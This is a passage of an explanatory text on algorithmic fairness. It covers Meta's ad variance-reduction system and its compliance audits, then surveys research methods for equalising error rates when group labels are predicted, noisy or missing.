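4. After every further *k* impressions, the system updates the counts.

Meta auctions each impression, and the ad with the highest score wins. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid, adjusted for how likely the person is to respond, plus a quality score. The controller multiplies only the adjusted bid. If a housing ad scores 4 + 1 = 5 and its strongest competitor scores 6, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the housing ad's score to 6 + 1 = 7, and it wins.

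The controller receives a numerical summary of a person's past behaviour towards ads and content, along with information about which groups have seen the ad too often or too rarely. It never receives an individual's sex or race. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) how it learns from group totals alone.

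Training takes place in a simulation. After each batch of *k* impressions, the controller receives a reward of +1 for every impression that went to an underserved group and −1 for every one that went to an overserved group. If women are underserved and a batch goes to nine women and six men, the reward is 9 − 6 = 3. The reward does not identify the nine women, but over many batches the controller can find a score for each kind of behaviour such that the scores in a batch add up to the reward. Behaviour that comes from a woman 80% of the time should end up with a score near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The controller raises the bid when the score is positive.

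In effect, the controller learns to infer people's groups from their behaviour without receiving anyone's group label. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with group membership, but notes that they also reflect many other influences, such as current events. For race, the totals come from BISG, so the controller learns its proxy for race from another proxy.

The system has separate controllers for sex and race, and it raises the bid only if both signal an increase. Otherwise it leaves the bid unchanged or, in a second version, lowers it.

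Privacy noise affects small ads more. Suppose the noise in one group's count has a standard deviation of 5 impressions per batch of 15. After 150 impressions, the accumulated error is about 16, or 11% of the total. After 15,000 impressions, it is about 158, or 1%. The system also has fewer chances to correct itself with small ads (10 batches in this example, compared with 1,000), so Meta expected it to work less well for them.

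### Meta's tests and the compliance results

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation and in a two-week experiment on Meta's live system. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, they measured how much the VRS reduced the share with a variance above 10%.

| Reduction in the share of ads above 10% | Bids raised only | Bids raised or lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, sex | 84% | 92% |
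| Simulation, race | 51% | 68% |
| Live system, sex | 54% | 76% |
| Live system, race | 30% | 54% |

These are relative reductions, so a 54% reduction would lower the share from, say, 40% of ads to 18%. The live results were weaker because the simulator does not fully reproduce real auctions and the live system needs extra infrastructure. Lowering bids made a large difference, particularly for race.

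The settlement requires a certain percentage of housing ads to stay within each variance limit. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department approved, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024) covers the first period with the final targets. Guidehouse's June and October reports have the same title and cover the next two periods. The table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

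| Ads within the limit | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions.

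Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from counts that Meta supplied and got the same results. It also found that in late 2023 about 10% of the samples of eligible users were less than three-quarters of the size Meta had requested, and that in early 2024 Meta left out some ads that belonged to several categories. Meta still met every target after Guidehouse allowed for these problems. However, Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no ads of its own, so it could do little to check whether Meta's counts were right.

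### An outside test with paired ads

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying ads. They ran each ad in pairs, one copy with the housing label that activates the VRS and one without. Meta does not allow housing ads to run without the label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two education programmes, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They tested each of the six ads three times for race and three times for sex, which made 36 pairs.

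Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers built their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race. For the race tests, they chose Black voters from one set of media markets and white voters from another. They could then work out the racial split from Meta's figures on where an ad appeared.

Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

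The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they used the average delivery of the VRS ads, 42% Black and 58% white, as the baseline. This baseline favours the VRS, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But about 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts were Black, which supports the estimate.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement's targets do not cover. Imana and colleagues tested how each label affected the audience of the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. Without a label, 60–65% of its impressions went to Black people. The housing label reduced this share to 43–44%, but a job or credit label reduced it only to 55–60%. The test used a single ad with three repetitions, but it suggests the system shifts the audience much less without binding targets. The settlement,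 including the duty to meet the housing targets, was due to end on 27 June 2026.

On the same budget, the VRS ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. Meta had written in 2023 that its adjustments do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on competing ads and quality.

The VRS may not have caused the whole increase in cost. Meta also removes inputs related to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, and less accurate predictions could make ads more expensive. Removing these inputs probably doesn't explain the change in racial balance, since Meta also removes them for job and credit ads, whose delivery changed much less. The two copies of each ad also had separate audiences, where they may have faced different competition.

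Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single VRS campaign did, and at a lower cost per person. A more balanced audience therefore does not require the VRS's extra cost. But the researchers knew everyone's group from the voter records. To do the same, Meta would have to assign each user an estimated race, which its privacy design is meant to avoid. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal numbers of impressions.

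### Meeting a target by showing fewer ads

The variance depends only on each group's share of impressions, so Meta can reduce it without showing the ad to anyone new. Suppose the ad in the earlier example has 1,000 impressions, 620 for men and 380 for women. The table shows three ways to bring the variance down to 10%.

| | Men | Women | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original delivery | 620 | 380 | 1,000 | 12% |
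| Move impressions from men to women | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Show the ad more to women | 620 | 414 | 1,034 | 10% |
| Show the ad less to men | 570 | 380 | 950 | 10% |

The last option, known as levelling down, makes men worse off without helping any woman. Any criterion that only compares rates has this weakness. The lender in the first section could reach demographic parity by cutting group A's approval rate from 57% to 36%, without approving any more applicants from group B.

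The VRS can level down directly by lowering bids. In a campaign with a fixed budget, money saved on one group can pay for more impressions elsewhere, but higher prices can use up the saving. In four of the six hair-product pairs, the VRS version reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. Six small pairs are too little evidence to establish how common this is. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total number of impressions, which would rule out the case in the last row of the table.

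The settlement's measure has other gaps:

- It counts impressions instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has equal delivery to both sexes.
- It treats sex and race separately. If an audience is evenly balanced on both, an ad that only Black women and white men see, in equal numbers, has no variance on either.
- It gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million.

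The equal weighting could matter a lot, because a few large ads account for most impressions. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could leave the largest 19% out of its balancing and still meet the 81% target for race. They present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta does it. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence against it, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than all ads with at least 300. But these figures do not separate out the very largest ads.

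Meta raised a different concern, that the baseline ignores how interested people are in an ad. If one group is much less interested in a certain kind of job, equal delivery could displace ads its members would find more useful. But Meta accepts that past injustice can shape people's interests, and it designed the VRS to reduce variance whatever the cause.

### Errors in estimated race and privacy noise

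The race targets apply to estimated race, so an ad can meet the limit by estimated race while exceeding it by true race. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and the 50% cut-off labels 30% of Black people as white and 5% of white people as Black. If Black people receive 38% of the impressions, the true variance is 12%. By estimated race, the Black share is 37.5% of the eligible audience and 29.7% of the actual audience, so the variance is 7.8% and the ad passes.

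This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who sees the ad. The VRS itself could make that untrue, because it rewards impressions for people labelled Black, whether or not they are Black. In the same audience, Black people whom BISG labels white account for 15% of eligible impressions. If they received only 3% of the ad's impressions, and correctly labelled white people made up the difference, the measured variance would be zero but the true variance would be 12%.

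The outside test is reassuring on this point because it took race from voter records instead of inferring it with BISG, and the VRS still brought delivery close to the baseline. But the test covered only Black and white voters in one state, so it doesn't show how well the system works for Hispanic people and other groups.

Guidehouse checked Meta's race estimates by running BISG on the same 10 million invented users. The two sets of counts for each racial category differed by at most about 0.02%. This confirms that Meta applied the formula correctly, but the check didn't test whether BISG estimates people's race accurately.

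Guidehouse also found that the choice of cut-off affects the results. On the invented data, raising it from 50% to 60% increased the share of larger ads within the 10% limit from 78.3% to 80.8%, but reduced the share of ads with at least 300 impressions within the 5% limit from 53.5% to 52.2%. The 2.5-point increase is larger than the margins by which Meta met the real target in late 2023 (1.3 points) and early 2024 (1.9 points).

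Privacy noise affects individual ads far more than the overall percentages. Meta processed the same invented data 30 times with fresh noise, and one ad's variance by race ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%. Yet the share of larger ads within the 10% limit was 78.5% with noise and 78.3% without it. Noise usually makes variance look larger, because it can only push a perfectly balanced ad's variance away from zero. It can make variance look smaller in the overall result if many ads are just above a limit, or if many have so few impressions that Meta has to replace negative noisy counts with zero. Guidehouse concluded that neither exception changed its verdict.

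The noise also makes Meta's figures harder to challenge, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy in any single ad to chance. Imana and colleagues object that Meta's descriptions of the VRS omit *k* and the privacy level ε, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a discrepancy chance could explain. They write that the reviewer also lacked these values, but Guidehouse's October report refers to an agreement between Meta and the Justice Department that defines the privacy parameters, so the reviewer probably knew at least ε.

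## Equalising error rates with a predicted group label

When the group label is missing, a developer can infer it from surnames and addresses, or train a separate model to predict it from other data, such as a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. The developer can then equalise error rates between the predicted groups. How much error rates still differ between the true groups depends on how often the predicted labels are wrong and for whom.

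### Why a noisy label often still helps

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) examines how errors in group labels affect the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. It assumes that the developer sets each group's approval probabilities using noisy group labels but knows each applicant's true group when making a decision. An employer might be in this position if it trains on third-party data but can ask its own applicants which group they belong to.

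They prove that post-processing cannot increase the disparity in true or false positive rates under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the label are unrelated to the classifier's decision.
- For each outcome, the label error rates of the two groups add up to at most 100%, and neither is 100%.

Even labels that are wrong for 40% of each group satisfy the second condition. When both conditions hold, the remaining disparity is at most (α + β) times the original. As in the correction for random errors, α and β are the shares of each recorded group who actually belong to the other group, but here they are counted only among people with the relevant outcome.

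The effect appears in the loan example from the first section, where the true positive rate is 75% in both groups throughout and 20% of labels are wrong at random.

| Labels used | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-processing | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 78.5% |
| True labels throughout | 30% | 30% | 0 | 72.5% |
| Noisy labels to set the rule, true labels to apply it | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 74.8% |
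| Noisy labels throughout | 32% | 20% | 12 points | 75.2% |

Random errors make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the method changes fewer decisions and loses less accuracy. The last row applies to most developers who predict the label, because they have no true label at decision time either. The theorem does not cover this case, in which the disparity still falls, but an audit by predicted group would show no disparity.

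Awasthi and colleagues tested a predicted label on survey data from 1,885 people. One model predicted who had used a given drug in the past decade. Another predicted sex from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and was wrong for 40% of people. For amphetamines, post-processing with predicted sex reduced the disparity in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points and in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5 points. The drug classifier's error rate rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, or to 35.2% when they used true sex labels. For cannabis, the disparity in false positive rates grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. This disparity also grew with true labels, so they attribute the increase to the small sample.

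### How 21 wrong labels can widen a disparity

The first condition matters much more than the number of label errors. In an example adapted from Awasthi and colleagues, each group has 400 people who would repay a loan. The lender approves 260 of them in group A (65%) and 240 in group B (60%), and it approves no one who would default. The predicted group label is wrong for 21 of the 140 people in group A who were rejected but would have repaid, and right for everyone else.

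The 21 errors move rejected people from recorded group A to recorded group B. The true positive rate is now 68.6% (260 of 379) in recorded group A and 57.0% (240 of 421) in recorded group B. The 5-point disparity therefore looks like nearly 12 points, so post-processing withdraws 17% of group A's approvals. Group A's real rate drops to 54%, while group B's stays at 60%. The disparity has grown to 6 points and changed direction, although fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.

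Experiments with real data gave similar results. When Awasthi and colleagues changed group labels only for people whose outcome the classifier had got wrong, the disparity on the Adult income data rose sharply even at moderate error rates. A developer without true group labels cannot test whether labelling errors are related to the classifier's decisions in this way.

### A worst case from two error rates

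Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, make no assumption about who gets the wrong group label. One party has features and group labels, and uses them to train a group predictor. The developer, who has features and outcome labels, receives this predictor and the share of all people it wrongly places in each group. The developer then calculates the largest disparity in error rates between the groups that is possible given these mistakes.

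Suppose the groups in the loan table are predicted, and the predictor is wrong about four of the 200 applicants, two in each predicted group. The true positive rate appears to be 75% in both groups (45 of 60 in A and 30 of 40 in B). In the worst case for group B, the two people wrongly placed in A are repayers whom the lender rejected, and the two wrongly placed in B are repayers whom it approved. Moving all four to their true groups gives rates of 47 in 60 for A and 28 in 40 for B, a disparity of 8.3 points. If instead the two wrongly placed in A were approved and the two wrongly placed in B were rejected, the disparity would be 8.3 points in favour of B.

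The range becomes lopsided if all four errors are members of B whom the predictor placed in A.

| | Two errors in each predicted group | All four errors in predicted group A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible disparity in favour of A | 8.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Largest possible disparity in favour of B | 8.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Worst case after the best correction | 8.3 points | 8.1 points |

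The best correction centres the range on zero. In the right-hand column, the lender would keep the true positive rate at 75% for predicted group A and raise it to 79.5% for predicted group B, deliberately leaving the two rates unequal. When the predictor makes equally many errors of each kind, the best correction is to equalise the predicted groups' rates, as a naive developer would.

To find the new decision rule, Bharti and colleagues use the same kind of linear programme as Hardt and colleagues. It minimises the expected loss while centring the ranges for both true and false positive rates. (Two signs in the printed programme are reversed, but the theorem behind it has them right.)

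The method has one condition, which the developer can check. For each outcome, every predicted group must contain at least as many approved people, and at least as many rejected people, as there are outsiders in that predicted group. Among classifiers that satisfy it, the lowest achievable worst case is

(U / 2) × (1/s_A + 1/s_B),

where U is the share of all people whose predicted group is wrong. The terms s_A and s_B are the shares of the population who belong to each group and have the relevant outcome, if everyone with a wrong label has that outcome. With a 10% minority and half of each group repaying, a predictor that is wrong for 2% of people, with both kinds of error equally common, allows a disparity of 22 points.

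Minimising the worst case can make the actual disparity larger. If the lender approved the four misplaced people as often as other repayers, equalising error rates between the predicted groups would also equalise them between the true groups. The centred rule would instead create a disparity of about 4 points in favour of B. Bharti and colleagues note that the naive correction sometimes leaves a smaller disparity between the true groups, but that the developer cannot know when.

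### Guarantees on X-rays and census data

In a simulation, Bharti and colleagues compared two group-label predictors, each wrong for 4% of people. When the errors were balanced, the naive and centred corrections both guaranteed a disparity of no more than about 15 points. When all the errors were of one kind, the naive correction gave a worse guarantee for false positive rates than leaving the classifier alone.

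Their main test on real data used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One neural network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex. The sex classifier was wrong for 2.3% of X-rays and misclassified women as men about twice as often as the reverse. After the centred correction, the guaranteed upper limit on the disparity in true positive rates fell from 10 percentage points to 6, while the expected loss rose slightly.

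The guarantee for false positive rates is much weaker. The published rates imply that no correction could bring the bound below about 28 points. Only around one X-ray in six has no recorded abnormality, so a few wrong labels could make up a large part of a group. The test therefore comes closer to certifying equal opportunity than equalised odds.

On Californian census data, where the task was to predict who has public health insurance, the sex predictor was wrong for 7% of people. By the same calculation, the lowest possible worst-case gap in true positive rates is nearly 40 points. The condition failed for false positive rates, so there was no guarantee for them. A predictor with 93% accuracy may therefore be too inaccurate for a useful guarantee.

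### Whether a more accurate predictor is better

Halving the number of errors roughly halves the lowest achievable worst-case bound. Accuracy is a less reliable guide when errors are random, because the shrinkage factor 1 − α − β also depends on how the errors are divided between the groups. With two groups of equal size, a predictor that is wrong for 15% of each group preserves 70% of the true disparity. One that is wrong for 40% of one group and none of the other preserves 71%, although its overall error rate is 20% rather than 15%. As Bharti and colleagues describe, Awasthi and co-authors showed in 2021 that, for a fixed number of random errors, the most unequal split between the groups gives the best measurement of disparity.

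Making the group predictor more accurate can also do harm. If a university's admissions model uses exam results and its sex predictor uses height, the predictor's errors are probably unrelated to the admissions decisions. Adding exam results to the predictor might make it more accurate, but would also make its errors related to the decisions, as in the example with 21 wrong labels.

Multiaccuracy is a better standard for this task than overall accuracy. A multiaccurate proxy may be wrong about individuals, but its probabilities must add up to the right number of group members in every set of people that a later classifier could approve. In the earlier search for a less discriminatory lending model, ten approvals for members of group B counted as only three, because the applicants lived in a neighbourhood where 70% of people belonged to group A. If the lender's classifiers can single out those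 ten people, their probabilities of belonging to B must add up to ten under a multiaccurate proxy. If the classifiers can only distinguish neighbourhoods, the proxy can use each neighbourhood's group shares.

*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) reports that Diana and colleagues showed multiaccurate proxies can be a good substitute for true labels, though with a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy. For equalised odds, the proxy's predicted probabilities of group membership must add up to the true number of group members among repayers and among defaulters. The most direct way to ensure this is to train the proxy on data that includes both group and outcome labels for some people, but the developer in Bharti and colleagues' setting has no such data.

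### Three weak predictors instead of one strong one

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, recommend inaccurate predictors, partly to protect privacy, but agree that using one directly is risky. On COMPAS, with race predicted from surnames, classifiers with a true disparity above 10 points appeared to have a disparity of only 2 points. Random forests also appeared fairer than decision trees when they were actually less fair, so a developer could have chosen the wrong model.

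They estimate the predictors' error rates by comparing three of them. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and each predictor is better than chance and equally accurate for both groups. If the first and second predictors agree about 62% of people, the first and third about 54%, and the second and third about 56%, then their accuracies must be 70%, 80% and 60%. With only two predictors, one rate of agreement cannot determine two unknown accuracies.

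The full method also estimates the groups' sizes and a separate error rate for each group. It does this separately for approved and rejected people, which allows the predictors' errors to be related to the decision. The developer then recovers the true rates by matrix inversion. On COMPAS and a dataset of celebrity photographs, Zhu and colleagues found the corrected disparities much more accurate than those from other methods, even when the COMPAS predictors were right only 69% of the time.

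The calculation above relies on the three predictors making unrelated errors among people with the same group and decision. Three models that all use surnames would tend to make the same mistakes. Their frequent agreement would then make them look more accurate than they are, and the correction would be too small.

The privacy argument is that a weak predictor reveals little about any one person, because its guess may well be wrong. But combining predictors reveals more. If three predictors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three give the same label for about 37% of people, and that label is right 93% of the time. A developer can limit this risk by keeping only the counts. Even then, a weak predictor doesn't give the guarantee that randomised response does, because its errors depend on a person's features instead of a random draw.

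### Enforcing fairness only where the group is certain

Kenfack and colleagues use a single predictor but ignore its less certain predictions. They train a neural network on the 20% of people with group labels and run it many times on everyone else, each time with randomly chosen parts switched off. A person's group is uncertain if the average prediction is close to even odds. They then train the final classifier, with fairness constraints, only on people whose group uncertainty is below a threshold. A second version keeps everyone but gives more weight to people whose group is more certain.

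The table shows averages over seven runs. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the disparities for demographic parity and equalised odds in percentage points. The sensitive attribute is observed in the test data, so these are true disparities.

| Labels used to enforce fairness | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1%, 17.1, 9.1 | 68.1%, 28.5, 32.5 |
| True labels | 82.9%, 0.5, 1.7 | 63.4%, 3.2, 4.1 |
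| All predicted labels | 82.9%, 0.9, 1.9 | 63.4%, 4.9, 8.0 |
| Certain predictions only | 83.0%, 0.7, 1.8 | 67.6%, 8.5, 7.4 |
| All predictions, weighted by certainty | 84.6%, 3.2, 2.7 | 67.2%, 2.7, 8.3 |

On Adult, leaving out people whose predicted label was uncertain made almost no difference. On COMPAS, it raised accuracy by 4 points but left a larger disparity in demographic parity than using every predicted label. The weighted version did better on COMPAS, with about the same demographic parity as true labels and nearly 4 points more accuracy, although its equalised odds disparity was twice as large. Kenfack and colleagues report that, with random forests, using only the certain predictions gave a better trade-off than true labels across a range of settings.

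They reason that a classifier can hardly discriminate against people whose features do not reveal their group, so constraints on those people reduce accuracy for little benefit. A comparison of five datasets gives this some support. The unconstrained classifier's demographic parity disparity was about 1 point on law school records, where their group predictor was right only 55% of the time, and 18 points on Adult, where it was right 85% of the time. However, COMPAS had the largest disparity (28 points), even though the predictor was right only 72% of the time.

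They also trained classifiers on only the people whose group was uncertain, with no fairness constraint. On Adult, this reduced the demographic parity disparity from 8 percentage points to 1, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, barely above the 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. The disparity may therefore have fallen mainly because the classifier predicted a high income for few people.

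Selecting people by how certain their predicted group is carries the same risk as using a cut-off in BISG, because the people selected may not represent their group. Kenfack and colleagues found that smaller groups were still reasonably well represented in the selected data, but warned that developers need to check this.

### Inferring groups without any labels

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, published in April, go further and infer the groups without a single true label. Their method applies to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and has three steps:

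1. A mixture model treats the population as a blend of groups with different typical features. It finds the blend that best fits the data and gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.
2. The method subtracts from every feature the part that these probabilities predict.
3. It trains the model on what remains, with a limit or penalty on the connection between predictions and estimated groups.

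The features must carry enough information to separate the groups. Separating two groups using yes-or-no features requires at least three features, for the same reason that Zhu and colleagues need three predictors. In one simulation with three groups, the theoretical guarantee of 95% accuracy required group averages about 4.3 standard deviations apart. Real features separate groups much less clearly. The method's ranking accuracy, the measure used earlier for BISG, was 70% for sex on Adult, 62% for race on COMPAS and 57% for sex in heart-rhythm data, compared with 50% for guessing.

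Lin and Booth report that the equalised odds disparity on COMPAS fell from 24.2 to 13.0 points, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. On Adult, the disparity fell from 4.6 to 2.5 points and accuracy from 85.6% to 83.7%. They caution that they measured fairness using estimated groups, so the true groups may benefit less.

The mixture model's groups need not match the sensitive attribute. On the Adult dataset, the model uses age, marital status and relationship status, so it might separate young single people from older married ones instead of women from men. The developer would then enforce fairness between the wrong groups, and could not detect this without some true group labels.

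### Guessing as a harm in itself

Inferring a person's group can wrong them even when the inference is accurate. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) object that inference lets an organisation define people without their say and often without their knowledge. A predictor may put people in a category they reject, and the category may reduce a complex and changeable identity to one value. Once the label exists, someone could use it to discriminate. They also warn that fairness could be used to justify more surveillance of whole communities, and that the organisations holding the data could decide what counts as unfair treatment.

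Andrus and Villeneuve do not conclude that organisations should never use demographic data. They think asking people directly poses the least risk to privacy, but acknowledge that many will not answer. Inferring the data instead is popular because it is cheap and covers everyone.

Bharti and colleagues reply that refusing to predict the label does not keep it out of decisions, because a model can learn it indirectly from other features. They also argue that their correction needs only aggregate information, so a developer could add differential privacy. Choosing the decision rule does need only aggregate information, but applying it requires a predicted group for every new person. Two patients with the same original prediction could therefore receive different results because a model guessed that one was a woman, and a woman mistaken for a man would get the rule for men.

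Kenfack and colleagues' method is less intrusive because it uses guesses only during training, and the finished classifier needs no group label. They offer the version that trains only on people whose group is uncertain as a further response to the ethical concern, because it imposes no constraint based on a guessed group. It still has to run the predictor on everyone to identify those people. With Zhu and colleagues' weak predictors, an organisation learns less about each person but puts more people in the wrong category. None of these technical changes gives people a say in whether an organisation guesses their group, or a way to correct the guess.

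## Training with no group label at all

A developer who has no group labels and does not want to guess them can still try to make a classifier work for everyone. The usual approach is to give more weight in training to people for whom the model does badly, in the hope that disadvantaged groups are among them. This can raise the accuracy of the worst-off group, but it can also give more weight to people whose outcome labels are wrong. It also does not aim for equal rates between groups, so a classifier can succeed by this standard and still fail every criterion in the first section.

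### The highest loss in any large group

Training normally minimises the average loss, where a person's loss is a number that grows with the size of the model's mistake. A group that makes up 10% of the data contributes only 10% of the average, so a model can do well on average and badly for that group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, instead limit the average loss of every group above a chosen size, such as 20% of people. Robust training with noisy labels guards against every group close to the recorded one. Here there is no recorded group, so the method guards against every set of people that is large enough. It minimises

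η + C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²),

where (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a person's loss exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it does not.

A short calculation shows why this protects a group that makes up a share α of the population. Even if nobody outside the group has a loss above η, the average squared excess across the population is at least α times the square of the group's average excess, so its square root is at least √α times the group's average excess. With C = 1/√α, the whole formula is therefore never smaller than the group's average loss, whoever the members are. For a 20% group, this C is 2.2. Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger value, 5.7, which is also valid but more cautious.

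During training, people with a loss below η have no influence, and everyone else's influence is proportional to how far their loss exceeds η. With η = 1, a person with a loss of 3 has twice as much influence as a person with a loss of 2.

For example, suppose the model is a single number and each person's loss is their distance from it. If 90% of people are near −1 and 10% are near +1, minimising the average loss gives a model of about −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of about 2. The robust method gives a model close to 0, where both groups have a loss of about 1.

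### When poorly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that retrain on their own users' data, such as speech recognition. People may stop using a service that works badly for them. The next model is then trained on less data from them and works even worse for them.

They simulated this with two groups of 1,000 users. In each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and the share of existing users who left equaled the group's error rate. A group's size therefore settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. At a 20% error rate, each group would have 5,000 users. If the rates moved to 2% and 50%, the groups would have 50,000 and 2,000 users, and the smaller one would supply about 4% of the data.

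One classifier would have served both groups well, and ordinary training started close to that classifier. But small random differences made one group slightly smaller, each round of retraining shifted the model a little further towards the larger group, and in most runs the smaller group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority was only 1% of the data, the robust model classified 75% of its members correctly.

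A second experiment tested autocomplete for tweets. The researchers trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 crowd workers then retyped ten tweets with the help of one model, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Because the workers retyped assigned tweets, the experiment shows how well the models handled each dialect, but not how its speakers would react.

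### Wrong outcome labels look like a minority

A loss can also be high because the recorded outcome is wrong, even though the model predicted the true one. Suppose a lender trains a model on ten past loans, eight to members of a majority and two to members of a minority, and a clerk recorded the wrong outcome for two of the majority's loans. The loss on each loan is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome.

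| People | Predicted chance of repayment | Recorded outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three majority repayers | 90% | Repaid | 0.11 |
| Three majority defaulters | 10% | Defaulted | 0.11 |
| One majority repayer, wrong label | 90% | Defaulted | 2.30 |
| One majority defaulter, wrong label | 10% | Repaid | 2.30 |
| Two minority repayers | 10% | Repaid | 2.30 |

With η = 1, the first six people have no influence and the other four each have a quarter of it. The method uses only the losses, and these four losses are identical. Any two of the four form a "group" of 20% with an average loss of 2.30, and only one of the six possible pairs is the minority.

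The problem gets worse once the model learns that the two minority members are likely to repay, because their losses fall and the two people with wrong labels receive all the weight. The model can then lower the highest loss only by making worse predictions for the two mislabelled people.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can easily resemble a minority, and they leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. They also consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers in lending, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of incomplete demographic data that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified people. This happens when the loss only counts mistakes. If 20% of predictions are wrong,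 the worst-off group of 20% is everyone with a wrong prediction.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to separate minorities from random errors by giving more weight only to people whom a simple rule can pick out. They train two models in turn. The learner predicts the outcome. The adversary receives each person's features and recorded outcome, and produces a score f between 0 and 1 that is high where the learner tends to make large errors. With n people in the data, each person's weight is

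1 + n × f / (sum of all scores).

The learner then trains on the weighted data, and the adversary looks for errors again. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, so none drops out of training.

In the example of ten loans, suppose the two minority members live in the south of the city and everyone else lives in the north. An adversary that gives southerners a score of 1 and northerners a score of 0 raises the minority's weight to 6 and leaves the others at 1, including the two people with wrong labels. This works only if the minority shares a trait that the adversary can detect. It also fails if the wrong labels follow a pattern. If they all came from one branch of the bank, for instance, the adversary would raise their weight too.

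Lahoti and colleagues kept the adversary simple because a more flexible one could single out individual outliers. A linear adversary worked best on their datasets. They measured ranking accuracy, the chance that the model scores a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. Each cell in the table shows this for the whole population and then for the worst-off group, averaged over ten runs. The last two methods use true group labels.

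| Method | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.8%, 86.7% | 81.3%, 79.0% | 74.8%, 67.4% |
| Robust method, original tuning | 87.4%, 84.3% | 66.2%, 63.8% | 61.9%, 57.2% |
| Robust method, tuned for overall ranking | 89.9%, 86.9% | 70.9%, 68.3% | 69.9%, 61.6% |
| Adversarial reweighting | 90.7%, 88.1% | 82.3%, 79.8% | 74.3%, 65.8% |
| Equal weight to each mix of group and outcome | 89.7%, 87.7% | 79.9%, 78.4% | 72.7%, 67.8% |
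| Penalty on disparity | 84.7%, 83.5% | 82.6%, 80.5% | 73.0%, 64.5% |

Adversarial reweighting improved the worst-off group's result by about 1 point on Adult and the law school data, and also improved the overall result. On COMPAS, the worst-off group lost 1.6 points. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this happened because race is hard to detect in COMPAS (a linear model predicted it correctly from the other data only 61% of the time) and because the outcome labels are known to be unreliable. The robust method did much worse than ordinary training on both the law school data and COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues believe it focused on noisy outliers in COMPAS.

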